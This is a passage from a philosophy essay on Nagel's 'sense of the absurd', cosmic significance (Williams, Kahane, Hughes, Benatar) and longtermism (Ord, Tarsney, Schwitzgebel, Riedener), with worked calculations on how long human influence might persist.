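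One answer is that there is no larger meaning to look for, because sense and purpose exist only within human life. Nagel finds this attractive but calls it an evasion, since people still ask "what am I doing here?" when science replaces religion. He also considers Camus's defiance, the humanist idea that humanity as a whole can give our lives a larger meaning, and a Platonist answer that starts from the universe. None of these satisfies him, and he settles for a "sense of the absurd".

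Malachowski, in *Intelligibility without meaning*, thinks Nagel is holding on to religious hopes he has no right to. He argues that the cosmos described by science is so large and complex that it makes little sense to say, as Nagel does, that "in each of us the universe has come to consciousness". Malachowski prefers Richard Rorty's view that people make meaning themselves and answer for it only to one another. His objection is a good reason to expect that the universe won't satisfy Nagel's longing. But Nagel doesn't expect it to either, and the objection doesn't show that the longing is confused.

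The later essay also brings Nagel closer to Camus. In 1971 he thought no conceivable world, even one with a God, would remove the difficulty. He now says a religion would answer his question if we could accept it, which makes the difficulty look much more like a human need that the world does not meet.

Not everyone has this need. Nagel thinks the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume felt no longing for harmony with the cosmos, and that most analytic philosophers are like him. Nagel insists that the question is real whether or not anyone is interested in it. Hume's life was still absurd by the 1971 definition, since he took it seriously and could step back from it. But if absurdity comes from a disappointed wish to belong to the universe as a whole, Hume seems to have escaped it, because he never had the wish.

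## Could humanity matter on the scale of the universe, and for millions of years?

Someone who doesn't wish to belong to the universe can still wonder whether humanity is important in it. The English philosopher Bernard Williams thought this worry was confused. In "The Human Prejudice", published after his death, he says people mix up failing a test of cosmic significance with finding out there is no such test. He calls the idea of absolute importance "a relic of a world not yet thoroughly disenchanted", meaning one where people still believe in God. He thought our activities can have or lack significance only from our own point of view.

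Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, replies that Williams has answered a different question. Williams treats cosmic significance as another name for objective value, which is value that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. But the size of the universe has nothing to do with whether objective value exists. If science leaves no room for it, a tiny universe would have none either. People who feel insignificant under the night sky are reacting to the universe's size, so their worry is probably about something other than objective value.

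Kahane doesn't think size can reduce our value either. Pain is bad because of what it feels like, and it would be just as bad in an infinite universe as in a tiny one. This badness is an example of intrinsic value, the value a thing has in itself, apart from its effects.

Importance is different because it depends on what else exists. Kahane's example is a tragedy that fills many pages of the *Didcot Gazette* but gets only a footnote in a history of Oxfordshire. The tragedy is just as bad in the history, but the history has more important events to cover. Something's cosmic significance is its importance considering everything in the universe, at all times. We can ask how cosmically significant something is even if all value comes from human attitudes, just as someone who thinks mathematics is a human creation can still calculate the age of the universe.

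This answers Williams's charge that the question makes no sense, but it doesn't show that a low ranking should trouble us. As Landau argued, whether it should depends on the standard we choose.

### Earth alone, and Earth among a million

In a second paper, Kahane, in *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, calls his account the value-impact view and uses it in an argument that goes roughly like this:

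1. How important something is within a domain depends on how much difference it makes to the domain's overall intrinsic value, compared with other things there.
2. So something's cosmic significance depends on how much difference it makes to the value of the whole universe, compared with everything else.
3. If only one thing in the universe has intrinsic value, it makes the greatest possible difference.
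4. Life on Earth has intrinsic value.
5. Therefore, if nothing outside the Earth has intrinsic value, life on Earth has the greatest possible cosmic significance.

Suppose that life on Earth, over its whole history, is worth 100 units, and that its importance is its share of the total value in the universe. If we are alone, that share is 100%. If there are a million civilisations, each worth 100 units, it is 0.0001%, even though nothing on Earth is different.

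One person's share of the universe's value is tiny whether or not we are alone. If ten billion people contribute equally to the Earth's value, each contributes one ten-billionth of it, and the same share of the universe's value if we are alone. With a million civilisations, that share of the universe's value falls to one part in 10^16. Kahane accepts this result. He thinks humanity might be the most important thing in the universe while nearly all of us are unimportant even on Earth, because there are so many other people.

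Treating importance as a share of total value is a simplification, because value can be negative. If our civilisation were worth 100 units and the only other one were full of misery and worth minus 100, the total would be zero and neither could have a share of it. We would then have to compare the size of the difference each civilisation makes.

The argument's condition is also demanding, since it requires that nothing else of value exist anywhere, at any time. Someone who thinks beautiful canyons are valuable even when nobody sees them will find trillions of rivals to the Earth. Kahane replies that God would obviously prefer a dull universe with conscious life to a lifeless one full of magnificent canyons. God would be a more serious rival, because a being of infinite value would make our share of the total value negligible. Kahane therefore reverses Craig's view and says that we can be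 central to the universe only if God does not exist.

However, a thing's share of the universe's value is a poor guide to how much we should do to protect it. If an asteroid destroyed the Earth, the loss would be just as large whether or not there were a million other civilisations. Kahane says that our extinction would matter less if other civilisations existed, which follows from his definition. He also suggests that being unique adds to our value, as it adds to the value of a broken antique statue. Perhaps it does, but hardly anyone would try less hard to save a city after learning that there were cities on other planets.

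### Must we affect the rest of the universe?

The philosophers David Benatar and Nick Hughes think Kahane has missed what people are worried about. Hughes (2017), in *Do we matter in the cosmos?*, points out that writers who lament our insignificance describe how small and short-lived we are, and never mention other civilisations. Imagining an otherwise empty universe makes him feel no better, and if anything worse. He thinks the real worry is our lack of power. He suspects that if we could steer distant stars and galaxies to suit our purposes, we would feel "rather pleased with ourselves". Benatar, whom Kahane quotes, argues that earthly life has no importance beyond the Earth because nothing we do has any effect there.

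Kahane answers by imagining a device that changes the orbits of planets in faraway galaxies. The planets are lifeless and always will be, so moving them makes nothing better or worse. The device would give us enormous effects across the universe, but it is hard to believe that this would make us important. Sisyphus's task would be no less pointless if he had billions of rocks to roll. Hughes's example seems more attractive because people who used galaxies for their own purposes would presumably be trying to achieve something worthwhile.

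So large effects are not enough for importance. Benatar could still say that importance requires large effects that make things better or worse. Kahane replies that a part can change the value of a whole without affecting the other parts. If a pleasant life ends in a short period of terrible suffering, the suffering makes the life much worse overall, though it has no effect on the earlier years. Similarly, what happens on Earth could decide whether the universe is good or bad overall without affecting anything on another planet. Kahane's other example is less convincing. He says Franz Kafka's novels would have been important even if Kafka's friend Max Brod had burned them unread, but many people would say they would have been good but not important.

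Kahane has the better account of what is worth wanting, but Hughes may still be right that we feel insignificant because we have so little power over the universe. Few people who feel small when they look at the stars would feel better if they learned that nobody lives there. Hughes doesn't think the feeling justifies despair, though, because power is valuable only as a means and most of what we care about is on Earth.

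### How long can anything we do last?

Kahane thinks that if we are alone, our efforts to avoid disaster have "a cosmic urgency". Derek Parfit similarly suggests at the end of *On What Matters* that if we are the only rational beings, what we and our descendants do may settle whether it was good overall that the universe existed. Toby Ord also connects the importance of humanity's survival with the possibility that we are alone in *The Precipice* (2020), his book about threats to our future.

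Ord is a leading advocate of longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists usually base their case on the number of people who could live in the future, which doesn't shrink if other civilisations exist. They also deny the factual premise of the million-years argument, that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. If we prevent human extinction this century and people are still alive in a million years, those people may owe their existence to us.

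Whether humanity could matter for millions of years depends on whether its effects persist. Suppose that each year there is a fixed chance *q* that something undoes a given effect. The probability that the effect survives for *t* years is (1 − *q*)^*t*, which is close to e^(−*qt*) when *q* is small. If the chance is 1 in 1,000 each year, the probability of lasting a million years is about 10^−435. If it is 1 in 1,000,000, the probability is about 37%.

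Our uncertainty about the yearly chance that an effect ends helps the longtermist. Suppose we are 99% sure that this chance is 1 in 1,000 but think there is a 1% probability that it is 1 in 1,000,000. The effect then has about a 0.37% probability of lasting a million years, which is small but vastly larger than the 10^−435 we would get if we were certain of 1 in 1,000. Nearly all of that 0.37% comes from the 1 in 1,000,000 case.

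The next century will see roughly 10^10 births. If births continued at that rate for a million years, there would be 10^14 future people, and the next century's share would be one in 10,000. *Against Longtermism* (Schwitzgebel 2022) illustrates longtermist reasoning with a larger figure, 10^18 lives, which it gets by multiplying ten billion lives by a hundred million years. But multiplying lives by years gives years of life. At 10^10 births a century, a hundred million years would contain about 10^16 people. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving them would be worth ten million lives in expectation, rather than the billion Schwitzgebel calculates. A longtermist would still consider that a very good reason to act.

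In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2020) accounts for both the size of the future and the fading of our influence. He compares spending $1 million on reducing the risk of human extinction with spending it on poor people now. To value the first option, he multiplies the value that civilisation would produce in each future year by e^(−*rt*), to account for our fading influence, and adds up the results. He then multiplies the total by *p*, the amount by which the money raises our chance of surviving the next thousand years.

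Tarsney's estimate of *p* is deliberately low. He supposes that if humanity spent all its labour for a thousand years on survival, it would raise its chance of surviving by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so *p* is 2 × 10^−14. The rate *r* covers any event that would cancel the difference we made, such as a later catastrophe or the arrival of another civilisation that would have replaced ours anyway. So it matters to a longtermist whether we are alone, because our extinction would be a smaller loss if another civilisation would eventually take our place.

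The published version of *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* compares reducing extinction risk with a vitamin A programme expected to provide 10,000 years of healthy life. Reducing extinction risk does more good if *r* is below about 0.000135 a year, assuming that our descendants settle other stars. The case is much harder to make if they never leave the solar system. For that scenario, the 2020 draft, which used cash transfers as the alternative, required *r* to be below about 0.00000004 a year.

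When Tarsney also accounts for our uncertainty about these figures, even small probabilities of a very safe and heavily populated future put reducing extinction risk far ahead. But that advantage may then rest on something like a 10^−18 chance of an astronomical benefit, and he thinks we can reasonably worry about basing decisions on such small chances.

### Schwitzgebel's objections

In his 2022 post, Schwitzgebel doubts that humanity will ever become safe. He thinks better technology will probably bring new dangers, and suggests that the risk of extinction is perhaps 1 in 100 or more per century. If it were 1 in 100, our chance of surviving a million years would be about 2 × 10^−44.

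Longtermism could still be right even if humanity is almost certain to disappear within a million years. A risk of 1 in 100 per century is about 0.0001 a year, slightly below Tarsney's threshold. At that level, reducing extinction risk would still do more good in his model than the vitamin programme, and nearly all the benefit would come within about 100,000 years. Schwitzgebel also accepts, in reply to a reader, that there may be a 1% chance of keeping the risk permanently low, and that his objection is then not enough without his other objections.

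Schwitzgebel's stronger objection is that we don't know what would help. A nuclear war that killed most people might frighten the survivors into being careful for thousands of years. He thinks we have good reason to avoid nuclear war for the sake of ourselves, our children and our grandchildren, and that speculating about the next million years can only confuse this reasoning.

In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel develops this into three arguments about events a billion or more years away. The first starts from the possibility that everything we do has infinitely many good and bad effects. If so, even raising a hand will have effects in a million years, and the factual premise of the million-years argument is false when "matter" means having effects. Schwitzgebel doesn't find this reassuring, because he argues that any chance of infinite effects on both sides swamps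 the finite effects we were trying to compare.

His second argument is that we are clueless about which of our actions would make things better after a billion years. Human extinction might even leave room for a gentler and longer-lasting intelligent species, perhaps descended from dolphins.

Schwitzgebel's third argument is that the expected benefit is negligible even if we can guess the right direction. If our influence has a 50% chance of breaking down each century, its chance of lasting a billion years is less than one in 10^1,000,000. As with the earlier calculation, such a tiny number depends on being sure of the rate. He also tries a more favorable assumption, a 1% chance of breakdown every million years, which gives about a 0.004% chance of lasting a billion years.

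The second argument is the hardest to answer, because knowing that an effect will last doesn't tell us whether it will be good. But Schwitzgebel limits the argument by conceding that if we could completely destroy the Earth, we could reasonably expect this to make the distant future worse. It seems to follow that preventing such an act could predictably make the distant future better. He would reply that we can't completely destroy the Earth now. He still supports much of what longtermists recommend, because he thinks it will probably do good over the next thousand years.

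### What follows from Nagel

Nagel doesn't discuss longtermism in "The Absurd", so any implications for it have to be inferred. The paper doesn't support neglecting the future. Nagel argues that if nothing we do now will matter in a million years, then nothing that will be the case in a million years matters now, but longtermists reject the premise that nothing we do now will matter then. Stepping back to view our lives from outside doesn't favour the present either, because from far enough outside, concern about a headache today looks as arbitrary as concern about one in a million years.

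But Nagel's arguments seem to rule out the hope that a vast future could save our present lives from absurdity. Someone who doubts the point of their career might look for a point in protecting trillions of descendants. On Nagel's account of larger purposes, that person can also step back and doubt the point of humanity's survival, and the descendants can do the same with their own lives. Being the only valuable thing in the universe would not help either, because the doubt is about whether our lives have the value that Kahane's argument assumes. Preventing extinction could be enormously worthwhile by our ordinary standards without making our lives any less absurd.

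Riedener cites Nagel in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation* when he says that a strong form of longtermism would require us to see our ordinary concerns as absurdly trivial compared with what really matters. This resembles Nagel's conflict between seriousness and doubt, since we would presumably go on caring about our jobs and families. But a longtermist judges those concerns to be small by some standard, whereas Nagel says that we find no standard at all when we step back.

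### Would equal concern make our lives less meaningful?

Riedener argues against the view that what we ought to do depends almost entirely on effects over millions of years. He accepts that we should do much more for the far future than we do now. The usual argument for the view he rejects is that even a one-in-a-billion chance of affecting 10^24 people means affecting 10^15 people in expectation. The argument assumes that we should care about each of those people as much as we care about people alive today.

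Riedener doesn't think that distance in time matters in itself. If the universe froze for a thousand years tonight and nobody noticed, we would have just as much reason to buy a present for a birthday tomorrow. He thinks it matters how our actions are connected to the good they do. In his main example, Egan donates sperm and Djamila raises the resulting child, Imani, who has a very good life. Imani's life adds more meaning to Djamila's life than to Egan's, even if Egan could have predicted how well it would go. Imani's friendships and her love of the accordion reflect Djamila's care and character, and Egan had almost nothing to do with them.

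When we try to help people who will live a million years from now, our position is like Egan's or worse. We can't foresee what will make their lives good, and countless other people and events will shape those lives more than we do. Riedener adds that acting for the sake of goods we can't imagine is inauthentic, like praising a soup we haven't tasted. He concludes that our lives would be less meaningful if we cared as much about far-future people as about our contemporaries, and that we often have most reason to help people living now.

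A longtermist can reply that the numbers are still overwhelming. If each far-future person counted 100,000 times less than someone alive today, affecting 10^15 of them would still matter as much as affecting ten billion of us. Riedener answers that always following such calculations would make a life alienated, however large the numbers were, so at some point the people around us must come first. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, warns that arguments against longtermism may prove too much. Putting the people around us ahead of any number of future people would be an example. Riedener avoids the worst of this problem by limiting the priority to some contexts, though he admits it is difficult to say which.

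His account of meaning is also open to question. Suppose a passer-by pulls a child they don't know out of a river, and the child lives happily for another eighty years. The passer-by has no more influence than Egan on the child's later friendships and interests, but the rescue could still be one of the most meaningful things the passer-by does. Preventing human extinction might be meaningful in the same way, at least for someone whose courage or skill clearly made the difference. Most people who work on the problem will change the odds only slightly and never learn whether they succeeded. They may find more meaning in raising their children, but that doesn't show they have less reason to do the work. People often have good reason to do things that add little meaning to their own lives, such as paying taxes that fund a hospital they will never visit.
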